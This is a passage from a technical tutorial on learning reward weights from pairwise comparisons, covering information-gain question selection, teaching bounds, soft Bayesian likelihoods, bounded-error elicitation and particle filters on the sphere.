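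*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) points out that volume removal fails for similar trajectories as well as identical ones. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to learn how fast to move, starting with a uniform prior from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal halves the range by having the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

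Volume removal nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which tended to stop at a local optimum before finding the useless global one. The noise formula can also help. To speed up sampling, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* approximates the probability of an answer as min(1, exp(D)), where D is the reward difference in favour of that answer. If the designer also scores questions with this formula, both answers to a question with two identical trajectories get probability 1, so the question removes no volume and gets the lowest possible score.

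Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions. The noisy respondents averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. The robot also learned faster with information gain. In a study with 15 people on two of the tasks and 12 on a real robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier. These results don't show that volume removal is worse when answers are error-free.

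### Comparisons chosen by someone who knows w*

The one-bit limit holds because the robot can't predict the answer. A person who knows w* can predict it, and so can pick a comparison whose answer removes more than half of the belief. Mirenzi and Admoni show that such a teacher can always remove at least half, provided that every constraint direction is available. Any hyperplane through w* has w* on its boundary, so w* remains whichever side is kept, and the teacher can keep the side with less mass. Tilting the hyperplane slightly then moves w* off the boundary and changes the removed mass by as little as we like.

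In the delivery example, every exchange rate between 2 and 4 was still possible after the first two answers. A teacher who knows that the rate is 3 can first show that 29 extra steps are better than ten patches, which raises the lower limit to 2.9 and gives 1.3 bits. She can then show that ten patches are better than 31 extra steps, which lowers the upper limit to 3.1 and gives 2.1 bits. Together, these two comparisons shrink the arc from 12.5 degrees to 1.1. A robot that halves the arc with each question needs four questions to narrow it as much.

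If the teacher uses 299 and 301 steps against a hundred patches, she still needs only two lessons, but the robot would need seven questions to match her. Mirenzi and Admoni cite the same pattern for a threshold on a line. A teacher can specify the threshold with two examples, while the number of questions a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the precision. They trace the general observation to Goldman and Kearns (1995).

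Two comparisons are enough here only because the weight direction is a single angle. With d features, fewer than d comparisons always leave some direction and its opposite both feasible, so even a teacher with perfect knowledge needs at least d comparisons to confine w* to a small region.

A teacher may also be able to narrow the belief faster with feedback other than comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares types of feedback and finds that comparisons constrain the reward most when the teacher can give unlimited feedback. When feedback is limited, demonstrations constrain it more per query. This fits the geometry, since one demonstration can imply many half-spaces, rather than the single half-space implied by a comparison.

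### The bit budget

Counting bits also gives a minimum number of rounds for a desired accuracy. Mirenzi and Admoni measure accuracy by the expected alignment φ, the average over the belief of the cosine between a candidate w and w*. It is 0 for a uniform belief on the sphere and 1 when only w* is left. They prove that if φ is at least 1 − δ, for some δ below ½, then the answers have given at least

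B = d(1 − 2δ)² / (2 ln 2) − 1

bits in total. The result assumes a uniform prior and hard cuts (updates that give zero probability to every contradicting weight), and the proof has four steps.

1. Let C be the cap of directions whose cosine with w* is at least 1 − 2δ. The quantity 1 − w·w* is never negative, and its average over the belief is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, it can exceed twice that value for at most half of the belief. At least half of the belief therefore lies in C.

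2. The belief is uniform on the feasible region R, so at least half of R's surface lies in C. This means that R can cover at most twice as much of the sphere as C does, or σ(R) ≤ 2σ(C).

3. A cap around a fixed direction becomes tiny as the dimension grows. A standard bound from convex geometry gives σ(C) ≤ exp(−d(1 − 2δ)²/2).

4. Combining the last two steps gives σ(R) ≤ 2 exp(−d(1 − 2δ)²/2). The total number of bits is log₂(1/σ(R)), and taking logarithms gives B.

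The budget B grows in proportion to d, regardless of how the comparisons are chosen. A robot that picks its own questions gets at most one bit per round on average, so it needs at least B rounds. A teacher can convey more than one bit per round, so B alone doesn't imply that the number of rounds she needs must grow with d.

K answers constrain w only within the K-dimensional space that their constraint directions span. Outside that space, the belief stays as symmetric as the prior, so the components of w there cancel out of the average cosine. Under a uniform prior, the part of w inside the space has an average squared length of K/d, and hard cuts don't change this, so φ can't exceed √(K/d). Reaching an alignment of 0.8 therefore takes at least 0.64 rounds per feature, even if the teacher knows w* and can use any constraint direction.

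### The simulation and the loose bound

For ten features and an alignment of 0.8, δ is 0.2 and the budget is

10 × 0.6² / (2 ln 2) − 1 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated learning with 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 features and averaged 50 trials, each with a random w*. The learner-guided robot always chose the most balanced cut it could find. It needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach an alignment of 0.8, or about 16 rounds with ten features. The bound of 1.6 rounds is a total that matches this rate only by coincidence, and it is a tenth of the 16 rounds the robot needed.

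Most of the gap comes from the proof. When d = 10, the cap of directions within 53 degrees of w* covers 2.6 per cent of the sphere, but the bound in step 3 only limits its share to 16.5 per cent, which loses 2.7 bits. Steps 1 and 2 lose more, because under them half of the belief can lie anywhere outside the cap. The smallest possible number of bits is about 8, because the largest region with an average cosine of 0.8 is a cap that reaches 41 degrees from w*, and it covers about 0.4 per cent of the sphere.

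A robot that chooses its own questions needs more than 8 bits, because it can't centre the remaining region on w*. If w* is a random point of the region, the average of φ is the squared length of the belief's mean vector. For φ to average 0.8, that length must be √0.8, or about 0.89. The largest region with such a mean vector is a cap of about 30 degrees, which corresponds to 12 bits. With balanced cuts, the robot needs at least 12 rounds, which is much closer to the 16 in the simulation. The remaining gap probably arises because flat cuts don't produce round regions and because the simulated robot learned less from each answer by only lowering the probability of weights that contradicted it.

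The budget also barely reflects the desired accuracy. With ten features it never exceeds 6.2 bits, even as the alignment approaches 1 and the true requirement grows without limit. With two features and an alignment of 0.8, it is negative, so it is uninformative for the delivery robot. Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that the bound is loose and use it only to show linear growth in d.

That linear growth was clear in the simulation, where Mirenzi and Admoni plotted alignment against rounds per feature and the curves for different numbers of features almost coincided. They also simulated teachers with access to w*. Each teacher sampled candidates from its model of the robot's belief and took the direction from each candidate to w*. The cut for such a direction keeps w*, removes the candidate and runs midway between them. The teacher also took the directions in which the belief varied most, and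 then chose the lesson that removed the most mass from its model.

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds per feature to reach φ = 0.8 | With 10 features | With 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 16 | 48 |
| Teachers who always knew the robot's belief | 0.8 | 8 | 24 |
| Four teachers unaware of each other's lessons | 1.1 | 11 | 33 |

The fully informed teachers needed half as many rounds as the robot. Their rate was close to the minimum of 0.64 rounds per feature, so a better teacher could have saved only a little more.

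The unaware teachers took turns of two rounds each, and each updated her model of the robot only with her own lessons. They lost more than a third of the advantage because some of their lessons repeated what the robot had already learned. In a further condition, the robot began each turn by reporting something it had learned that was missing from the teacher's model. This reduced the number of rounds needed to about 0.95 per feature. When the robot instead reported only its average belief, the reports helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

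These figures assume that every constraint direction is available, and they apply to a single alignment target. The ratio need not stay at two at higher precision, because the robot needs more rounds as precision increases, while a teacher with unrestricted directions can in principle finish with d well-placed comparisons.

### Removal and aim

With ten features, the fully informed teachers took 8 rounds to reach an alignment of 0.8, which requires at least 8 bits. They could therefore have averaged only about one bit per round, hardly more than a robot gets from balanced cuts. The number of bits alone can't explain why they were twice as fast, and which part of the belief an answer removes also matters.

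Mirenzi and Admoni separate the two effects. Let V be the removed mass, μ⁺ the average cosine with w* over the part of the belief that an answer keeps, and μ⁻ the average over the part it removes. The alignment before the answer is the weighted average of the two:

φ = (1 − V)μ⁺ + Vμ⁻.

After the answer, only the kept part is left, so the new alignment is μ⁺. Solving for μ⁺ and subtracting φ gives the gain:

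Δφ = [V / (1 − V)] × (φ − μ⁻).

The first factor, the removal, depends only on how much belief the answer deletes. For an answer that gives b bits of information, it equals 2^b − 1, or 1 for a one-bit answer and 3 for a two-bit answer. The second factor, the aim, is positive if the deleted weights were worse aligned with w* than the belief as a whole, and negative if they were better aligned.

The delivery robot can reach the same final arc by two sequences of answers:

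| Answer | Removed mass | Bits | Removal | Aim | Alignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First sequence* | | | | | |
| Two extra steps over one patch | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One patch over four extra steps | 93% | 3.8 | 13.4 | 0.07 | 0.997 |
| *Second sequence* | | | | | |
| A route over one with two more patches and one more step | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One patch over four extra steps | 43% | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
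| Two extra steps over one patch | 88% | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0.06 | 0.997 |

The opening answer in each sequence gives one bit, but the alignment rises to only 0.09 in the first sequence and to 0.63 in the second. In the second, the answer's constraint direction is only 8 degrees from w*, so the half-circle it keeps is almost centred on w*. The next answer in the first sequence has a constraint direction slightly further from w* than the opening one, but it still raises the alignment by 0.91 because it removes so much of the remaining half-circle.

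In the second sequence, the same answer about four extra steps removes 43 per cent of the belief and lowers the alignment from 0.63 to 0.60. Before the answer, the belief extends 82 degrees from w* on one side and 98 degrees on the other. The answer removes nearly all of the shorter side, where the weights have an average cosine of 0.68 with w*. Most of the remaining belief is on the longer side, which extends further from w*, so the average alignment falls even though the answer is correct and w* remains in the belief.

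The bits from that answer still count toward the total. The next answer removes nearly all of the longer side, and both sequences total 4.8 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni's teachers chose lessons by removed mass alone because bits, unlike gains in alignment, accumulate across answers. A teacher with only one lesson left would do better to choose the one that most improves alignment.

The average alignment over the respondents that the belief allows can't fall in this way. As noted above, the average of φ over those respondents is the squared length of the belief's mean vector. Each of the two possible answers would give the belief a new mean vector. Weighted by the answers' probabilities, these two vectors average to the current one, and the average of their squared lengths is at least the squared length of their average. A robot that chooses its own question can therefore expect the alignment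 to rise or stay the same, although a particular answer may lower it.

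## Softened updates and contradictory answers

Suppose the respondent has correctly preferred two extra steps to one mud patch. The designer then asks whether the respondent would walk four extra steps to avoid a patch, and she absent-mindedly picks the detour. Her answer gives the constraint −w_mud + 4w_step ≥ 0, so a patch must be at least as bad as four steps. For w* = (−3, −1), the left-hand side is 3 − 4 = −1, so the hard cut gives w* zero probability.

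The wrong answer removes only 7 per cent of the belief, but that includes w*. Later answers can't bring w* back, because Bayes' rule multiplies its current probability, which is zero. The next question might compare two patches of mud with seven extra steps. The respondent correctly chooses the mud, since two patches are as bad as six steps to her, and her answer implies that a patch is no worse than 3.5 steps. No weights on the sphere fit all three answers. Bayes' rule then fails, as it does with ties, because the latest answer had a probability of zero.

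A designer who sees an empty region at least knows that something went wrong. If the designer had asked about one patch and five extra steps instead, the respondent would again have correctly chosen the mud, and exchange rates between four and five steps would have remained. That arc is only 2.7 degrees wide, so the belief looks precise, yet it excludes w*. Even occasional mistakes are likely to exclude w*. If each answer independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, w* remains in the region after 20 hard cuts only 36 per cent of the time.

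Contradictions can also arise when nobody misreports a preference. Lee and colleagues use a belief to describe what a human student thinks the robot's weights are. Demonstrations add constraints to this belief. If the student then fails a test on something the demonstrations covered, her answer contradicts those constraints. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier student models, which relied on exact constraints, couldn't handle this conflict well.

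### Soft likelihoods

A soft update lowers the probability of contradicting weights but keeps it above zero. Let Δ be the unnormalised feature difference, preferred trajectory minus rejected one, so that Δ = ‖Δ‖a. The most common choice is the logistic likelihood, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δ)).

A simpler model assumes that the respondent picks the worse trajectory with a fixed probability ε, however large the difference in reward. P(y | w) is then 1 − ε if w agrees with the answer and ε if it doesn't. Each answer that w contradicts divides its probability by (1 − ε)/ε relative to weights that agree with the answer, which is a factor of 19 when ε is 5 per cent. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of a weight vector depends only on how many answers it contradicts.

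The approximation that *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* uses for faster sampling is a clipped exponential:

min(1, exp(w·Δ)).

It isn't a true probability, because its values for the two possible answers add up to 1 + exp(−|w·Δ|) instead of 1. Dividing by that sum gives exactly the logistic likelihood.

Lee and colleagues define their update directly on the sphere. It is uniform on the side that agrees with the answer and follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution on the other side. This distribution is the counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. Its density at a unit vector x is

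p(x) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·x),

where μ is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0 is the concentration. The constant that makes the density integrate to one is

C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / [(2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2−1)(κ)],

where I_(d/2−1) is a modified Bessel function of the first kind. With three features, the constant simplifies to κ / [2π(e^κ − e^(−κ))]. When κ = 0, all directions are equally likely. When κ is large, the distribution resembles a normal distribution around μ with a standard deviation of about 1/√κ radians in each direction, or 18 degrees for κ = 10.

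For an answer with constraint direction a, we set μ = a and use the von Mises–Fisher density only where a·w < 0. Lee and colleagues rescale it so that it meets the uniform part at the boundary. (Their printed constants appear to leave a step of a factor of two there, contrary to that description.) If the uniform part has height h, the whole function is

h if a·w ≥ 0, and h exp(κ a·w) if a·w < 0,

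which equals h · min(1, exp(κ a·w)). Bayes' rule cancels the constant h. Since w·Δ = ‖Δ‖(a·w), what remains is the clipped exponential with κ in place of ‖Δ‖.

The table compares the likelihoods for unit weight vectors at different angles from the boundary.

| Likelihood | 30° on the wrong side | 10° on the wrong side | 10° on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed error rate of 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
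| Logistic, ‖Δ‖ = 10 | 0.007 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Clipped exponential, ‖Δ‖ = 10 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Uniform and von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10, h = 1 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 1 |

At 10 degrees on the wrong side, a·w = −sin 10° = −0.174, so the exponent is −1.74. The clipped exponential is e^(−1.74) = 0.18, and the logistic likelihood is 0.18/1.18 = 0.15. The logistic likelihood also varies among weights on the right side and is higher for those that predict the answer more confidently.

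With κ = 10, the wrong answer about four extra steps multiplies the probability of w* by 0.46 before normalisation, instead of by zero. The correct answer about two patches and seven steps then leaves w* at 0.46 and lowers a rival exchange rate of five steps per patch to 0.45. A second correct answer to the same question would lower the rival to 0.20, so w* can recover.

The likelihoods differ most when someone makes a mistake on an easy question. Suppose the respondent presses the wrong button and chooses a sixty-step detour to avoid ten patches. With w* scaled to unit length, the clipped exponential with the unnormalised Δ multiplies its probability by 0.00008, which is almost as damaging as a hard cut. With κ fixed at 10, the factor is 0.21, because the update depends only on the angle between w* and the boundary. A 5 per cent error rate gives a factor of 1/19, or about 0.05, relative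 to weights that agree with the answer. A designer who expects mistakes on both close comparisons and easy ones can mix the logistic likelihood with a small fixed error rate, which prevents any single answer from nearly eliminating w*.

### The hard cut as a limit

As κ grows, the clipped exponential approaches the hard cut, because exp(κ a·w) tends to zero where a·w < 0 and the likelihood stays at one where a·w ≥ 0. The logistic likelihood with κ in place of ‖Δ‖ does the same, except that weights exactly on the boundary stay at ½, which doesn't matter because the boundary has zero area on the sphere. A fixed error rate gives the hard cut as ε goes to zero.

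Weights near the boundary take longest to disappear. For κ = 100, the likelihood is about 0.00000003 at 10 degrees on the wrong side, but 0.17 at 1 degree. In general, the clipped exponential falls to about 37 per cent roughly 1/κ radians past the boundary. For κ = 10, that angle is 5.7 degrees, which is larger than the 4.4 degrees between the exchange rates of three and four steps per patch.

Repeating a question has the same effect as raising κ. If the respondent gives the same answer n times, the combined likelihood is

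[min(1, exp(κ a·w))]^n = min(1, exp(nκ a·w)).

Under hard cuts, repeating a question and getting the same answer adds no information, but under soft updates it shifts more probability toward the reward functions that agree with that answer. This shift is justified only if the respondent's mistakes are independent across repetitions. If the respondent misreads the map in the same way each time, repeating the question increases confidence in the wrong answer.

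### Length as confidence

We can write any w in the unit ball as w = su, where u is a direction and s is a length between 0 and 1. The exponent w·Δ then becomes s‖Δ‖(a·u), so s‖Δ‖ takes the role of κ. Two vectors with the same direction represent the same trade-offs, but the shorter one represents less consistent choices. The respondent's answers can show which vector fits better.

In the earlier choice between the road and the muddy shortcut, the respondent picks the road with a probability of 72 per cent if w* has unit length and 62 per cent if it has half that length. If she picks the road in all 20 of 20 independent repetitions, the odds of the longer vector against the shorter one increase by a factor of 23. If she picks it only 12 times, those odds roughly halve.

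The clipped exponential handles the length of the weight vector less well. Its value is at its maximum of one for any weights that agree with an answer, so correct answers never favour a longer vector, while contradictions favour a shorter one. The zero vector has a likelihood of one for every answer. The true logistic value is ½ per answer, so after 20 answers the approximation overstates the zero vector's likelihood by a factor of about a million. A uniform prior on the ball offsets some of this, since only 1/2^d of a d-dimensional ball lies within half its radius. The convergence guarantee in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* does not account for the error from this approximation.

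On the unit sphere, every vector has length one, so w can't carry information about consistency. The confidence has to come from ‖Δ‖, κ or a separate parameter. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses a separate parameter in its model of how people learn what someone else values by watching that person's choices. The likelihood has a temperature, fitted to each participant, that represents how random the participant believes the other person's choices are. A second temperature, applied to the model's own predictions, separates noise in the participant's responses from noise in the observed choices.

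A separate parameter also avoids a limit of the unit ball, where confidence can never exceed ‖Δ‖. If the designer records the features in large units, the numbers in Δ are small, and even a perfectly consistent respondent can look erratic.

### Soft updates for noiseless answers

Mirenzi and Admoni use a soft update in their simulations even though the simulated answers are always correct. They don't explain the choice, but finite samples offer one likely reason. With ten features, their robot represents its belief by 2,500 candidate weight vectors. If each hard cut removed half of them, fewer than one would remain on average after 12 answers, and the robot needed about 16 to reach the target alignment. A soft update keeps candidates just across the boundary, some of which may be closer to w* than any candidate on the right side. (A particle filter can also replace or reset its candidates.)

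Human error is another reason to soften updates. Mirenzi and Admoni used the same kind of learner with 101 people, who taught a robot by dragging tableware into a better and a worse arrangement. People can easily get such pairs slightly wrong. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* uses Lee and colleagues' combination of uniform and von Mises–Fisher parts for human learners, whose beliefs the robot can only estimate.

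Under hard cuts, three measures of an answer's bits are equal: minus log₂ of its probability, the information gained from it, and the number of times it halves the feasible region. Under soft updates, they differ. For the first delivery answer, under the logistic likelihood with ‖Δ‖ replaced by κ = 10, each of the two possible answers still has a probability of ½, which corresponds to one bit. The information gain is only 0.85 bits, because the respondent's possible mistakes account for the other 0.15. The feasible region doesn't shrink at all, since every direction keeps a positive probability, and the half of the circle that contradicts the answer retains about 4.5 per cent of the belief.

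The split of the alignment gain into removal and aim also no longer applies. If L(w) is the likelihood of the answer, the gain for any update is

Δφ = Cov(L(w), w·w*) / E[L(w)],

where the covariance and the average are over the current belief. Replacing L(w) with a hard cut's zeros and ones recovers the earlier formula.

An out-of-date teacher's lag can't be measured in bits either, because soft updates leave both the robot's region and the region in the teacher's model as large as the sphere. Mirenzi and Admoni instead use the earth mover's distance, the least total movement, measured as probability times angle, needed to turn one belief into the other. They use the simulation to test the predicted direction of the effects, not the number of bits.

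Softening also reduces precision when the answers are correct. In the earlier example, a teacher showed that ten patches are better than 31 extra steps. A hard cut would therefore rule out an exchange rate of four. With κ = 10, that rate keeps 51 per cent of its probability relative to w*. The clipped exponential with the unnormalised Δ leaves it 11 per cent.

### Bounded errors

A designer can also keep hard cuts but move them back by a safety margin. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare outcomes of a transplant system, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They assume that no answer misjudges the difference in reward by more than δ. A preference then implies only that w*·Δ ≥ −δ, and "too close to call" implies that |w*·Δ| ≤ δ.

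If we use non-negative weights that sum to one, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, the delivery respondent's weights are 0.75 on mud avoided and 0.25 on steps saved. In her wrong answer about four extra steps, she misjudges the gap by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If δ = 0.25, exchange rates between 3 and 4.1 fit all three answers that previously left no feasible weights. The true rate of 3 is at the lower end of this range. The margin also loosens the constraints from correct answers, so the two-step answer alone now allows rates down to 1.4 instead of 2.

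Zilberstein and colleagues combine two methods, and errors affect their guarantees differently. The first method repeatedly cuts the remaining region near a centre. It sets no advance limit on the number of questions, but it can certify its accuracy afterwards. If no two remaining weight vectors are more than ε apart, each is within ε of w*. This holds even with wrong answers if δ bounds every error, because w* then stays in the region. If δ is too small, w* can be cut from the region and the certificate may be false. A large δ may prevent the region from shrinking enough to certify accuracy ε. Even when every answer is correct, all allowed weights within δ/√2 of w* remain after any sequence of questions, because the outcomes in a question are never more than √2 apart.

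The second method, iterative sieving, sorts a sample of outcomes by asking for comparisons, then uses the order to eliminate other outcomes without further questions. With noiseless answers, it reaches accuracy ε in a bounded expected number of questions. Like the test for redundant answers, the eliminations rely on sums of earlier inequalities with non-negative weights. In the delivery example, the inequality for two steps over two patches was three times the two-step inequality plus the four-step one. If each of those two inequalities can be wrong by δ, their combination can be wrong by 4δ.

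To limit this growth, Zilberstein and colleagues allow only combinations whose multipliers add up to at most B. An outcome that the method eliminates can then be better than the one it keeps by at most

ε_env + Bδ,

where ε_env is the tolerance in the elimination test. A smaller B gives a safer test but eliminates fewer outcomes, so the original bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

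In simulations with six features and a target accuracy of 0.05, Zilberstein and colleagues added a random error between −δ and δ to each comparison. At δ = 0.1, the combined method's estimate stayed within a distance of 0.35 of the true weights, with both scaled to unit vectors. This error was 30 per cent lower than that of a binary search that needs about as many questions when there is no noise, but it was still seven times the target and corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees.

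The researchers also tested the method with 26 people, who answered about 40 questions each and then ten more as a check. Among check answers other than "too close to call", the learned weights predicted 80 per cent exactly and 93.6 per cent within a margin of 0.1. About two thirds of the disagreements therefore fall within the margin, which fits a likelihood in which mistakes occur mainly on close calls. The remaining 6.4 per cent of answers exceed it, so a bound of 0.1 on everyone's errors may be too small. Some of the disagreements, however, may come from errors in the learned weights rather than in the answers.

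## Particle filters on the sphere

A list of constraint directions describes the feasible region exactly, but it doesn't directly give the belief's average direction or the share of the belief that a question would remove. Both are integrals over the belief, and with more than a few features they have no convenient formula. A particle filter replaces them with sums over a finite sample of candidate weight vectors, called particles. Each particle has a share of the probability, called its mass. To estimate the removed mass V of an answer, we add up the masses of the particles that contradict it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same approximation for people who choose among several options.

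### One update, step by step

1. Draw N directions w₁, …, w_N from the prior. For a uniform prior on the sphere, these are normal vectors divided by their lengths. Give each particle the mass m_i = 1/N.

2. When an answer y arrives, multiply each mass by the likelihood of the answer: m̃_i = m_i P(y | w_i).

3. Normalise, so that the masses add up to one again: m_i = m̃_i / (m̃₁ + … + m̃_N).

4. Compute the effective sample size, N_eff = 1 / (m₁² + … + m_N²).

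5. If N_eff is below a threshold, often N/2, draw N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their masses, and reset all masses to 1/N.

6. Move the copies apart, so that they represent different candidates.

The program repeats steps 2 to 6 for each answer. The likelihood in step 2 can be a hard cut or any of the soft likelihoods from the previous section.

Suppose 1,000 particles have equal masses and 500 of them contradict an answer. A soft update multiplies the masses of those 500 by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. The total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. After normalisation, each particle that agrees with the answer has a mass of 1/600, and each one that contradicts it has 1/3000. The effective sample size is

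N_eff = 1 / (500/600² + 500/3000²) ≈ 692.

A hard cut would leave 500 particles with a mass of 1/500 each, and N_eff would be exactly 500.

The effective sample size is the number of equal particles that would give about the same precision. If the designer uses the 1,000 unequal particles to estimate how much of the belief a balanced question would remove, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 equal particles. Clemson University's *Lecture Notes* derive the effective sample size from how much the masses vary. The formula is N_eff = N/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the masses divided by their mean. In the example, CV is 0.67, and the formula gives the same number as step 4.

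According to a lecture from Linköping University, N_eff is only an estimate, because the exact effective sample size involves an average that we can't compute. The estimate depends only on the particles in the sample, so it can be high even if none of them is near w*. For example, suppose the likelihood uses a fixed error rate of 5 per cent and every particle contradicts an answer. All masses are then multiplied by 0.05, normalisation restores them, and N_eff doesn't change.

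### Depletion

Hard cuts remove particles, and steps 1 to 4 never create any. If each answer removes half of the belief, about N/2^k particles remain after k answers.

In the delivery example, if 1,000 particles are spread evenly around the circle, 500 remain after the answer about two extra steps and about 35 after the answer about four extra steps. The teacher's two lessons with ten patches of mud would leave about three particles. Her finer lessons with a hundred patches would leave a third of a particle on average, so usually none would remain. The sample would then no longer represent the feasible region, even though the region still contains infinitely many directions, including w*.

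Problems start before the last particle disappears. With one particle left, the answer to every question seems certain, so no question has any expected information. A robot that stops asking when questions are no longer informative would then stop, even if the feasible region is still wide.

With balanced hard cuts, 2,500 particles run out after about 11 answers, fewer than the 16 or so that the ten-feature robot needed. Adding particles hardly helps, because doubling their number allows only one more answer. To have 100 particles left after 16 answers, the robot would have to start with 6.5 million.

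Soft updates slow depletion. The table shows what happens to 2,500 particles without resampling, assuming each new answer splits every group of equally weighted particles in half.

| Balanced answers | Particles left after hard cuts | Effective size, factor 0.2 | Effective size, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,731 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 78 | 398 | 1,476 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 44 | 785 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 7 | 463 |

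The gentler factor preserves more particles, but it misrepresents a respondent who makes no mistakes. Under the fixed-error model, a factor of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong, and a factor of 0.2 means one in six. The belief therefore stays much wider than the answers justify.

In *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023) raise a similar objection to earlier work on explaining a robot's goals to people. That work drew a set of possible beliefs once and then changed only their relative probabilities, which made the result sensitive to the initial draw.

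### Resampling

Resampling concentrates computation on the more probable candidates by making several copies of particles with large masses and dropping most particles with tiny masses. The simplest method, called select with replacement in the Clemson notes, draws N particles independently, with probability proportional to mass. Systematic resampling uses a single random number. It lays the masses end to end on a line of length one, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1/N, and takes the particle at that point and at every step of 1/N after it. A particle with mass m_i gets Nm_i copies, rounded up or down.

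If the designer resampled right after the soft update above, a particle that agrees with the answer would get 1.67 copies on average, and one that contradicts it would get 0.33. Systematic resampling gives every agreeing particle one or two copies and keeps about a third of the others, so about 667 different directions survive. With independent draws, some agreeing particles get no copies by chance, and about 547 directions survive.

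Either way, resampling loses some directions, which is one reason to do it only when N_eff is low. With a threshold of N/2, the designer wouldn't resample at an effective size of 692. A second answer that split both groups in half would reduce the effective size to about 479, and the designer would then resample.

KLD-resampling also adjusts the number of particles. It divides the sphere into small cells and counts the number k of cells that the new sample occupies. It keeps drawing until the sample size reaches

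n = χ²_{k−1, 1−δ} / (2ε),

where the numerator is the value that a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. With that probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the sample and the distribution it comes from is at most about ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a belief that occupies 100 cells needs about 1,350 particles, and one that occupies ten cells needs about 220. Lee and colleagues describe this as a bound on the distance from the true posterior. But the draws come from the old particles, so if those particles miss part of the posterior, the new sample misses it too.

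Resampling doesn't create new directions. After the two delivery answers, it would turn the 35 survivors into 1,000 particles with only 35 distinct directions. The effective sample size would return to 1,000 because it depends only on the masses, so a designer should also count the distinct directions.

Repeated resampling makes this worse. According to the Linköping lecture, after enough resampling, all current particles descend from a single particle at any given earlier time. In its example, this takes 19 steps. If the particles track something that moves, such as a vehicle, the descendants differ because they have moved since. Reward weights stay fixed, so without step 6 all the particles would become copies of one vector.

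*QUIVER* (2026), a method for optimising several objectives at once, illustrates the shortened algorithm. It draws vectors of non-negative weights that sum to one, multiplies each vector's probability mass by the likelihood of each answer, and resamples with replacement when the effective sample size drops below half the number of particles. Updates are fast because they take time proportional to the number of particles. As described, though, they never introduce weight vectors beyond those in the initial draw. This is adequate when a user answers a few noisy questions about a few objectives, but a long series of precise answers would leave too few distinct candidates.

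### Jitter and its bias

Jitter moves each copy by a small random amount. On the sphere, the program can replace a particle w with a draw from a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on w, with a high concentration κ_J. It can also rotate w by a small random angle, or add a small normally distributed vector and rescale the result to length one. In the delivery example, jitter turns the 35 directions into 1,000 different ones.

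The price is that the belief becomes wider than Bayes' rule allows. A draw from the von Mises–Fisher distribution is on average a shortened copy of w, and for high concentrations the shortening factor is about

A ≈ 1 − (d − 1)/(2κ_J).

Jitter therefore multiplies both the belief's mean vector and the expected alignment φ by A. Apart from sampling error, it doesn't change the mean direction, so ρ is unaffected. With ten features and κ_J = 450, a typical particle moves by about 8 degrees and A is 0.99. Ten such moves with no answers in between would lower φ by about 10 per cent. Further answers reverse some of this loss, because they remove some of the particles that moved away from w*.

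Under hard cuts, jitter also puts particles back into regions that earlier answers have ruled out. The delivery robot's arc is 12.5 degrees wide. If jitter moves each particle by a normally distributed angle with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, about 13 per cent of the particles end up outside the arc, at exchange rates below two or above four steps per patch. The program already applied the answers that excluded those rates in step 2 and doesn't apply them again, so these particles stay until a later answer happens to remove them.

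Smaller jitter reduces both problems but separates the copies less. A fixed jitter size is hard to choose because a move that is negligible at the start can be larger than the whole feasible region near the end.

### Moves that keep the target distribution

A designer can remove this bias by checking each move against all the answers so far. With hard cuts and a uniform prior, the program proposes a small random move that is as likely as its reverse. It accepts the move if the new direction satisfies every constraint, and otherwise leaves the particle where it is. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a kind of Markov chain move that leaves a chosen distribution unchanged, here the uniform distribution on R. The particle has to stay put after a rejected move, because repeating the proposal until a point landed inside R would leave too few particles near the boundaries.

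*Distill-Belief* (2026) uses such moves in another field, where a sensor must locate a source from its plume. The filter applies systematic resampling when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of N, then makes a few Metropolis–Hastings moves. It shapes the proposed moves to match the particles' current spread, so the moves shrink as the belief narrows. With soft likelihoods, the acceptance rule compares how well the old and new candidates fit all the data.

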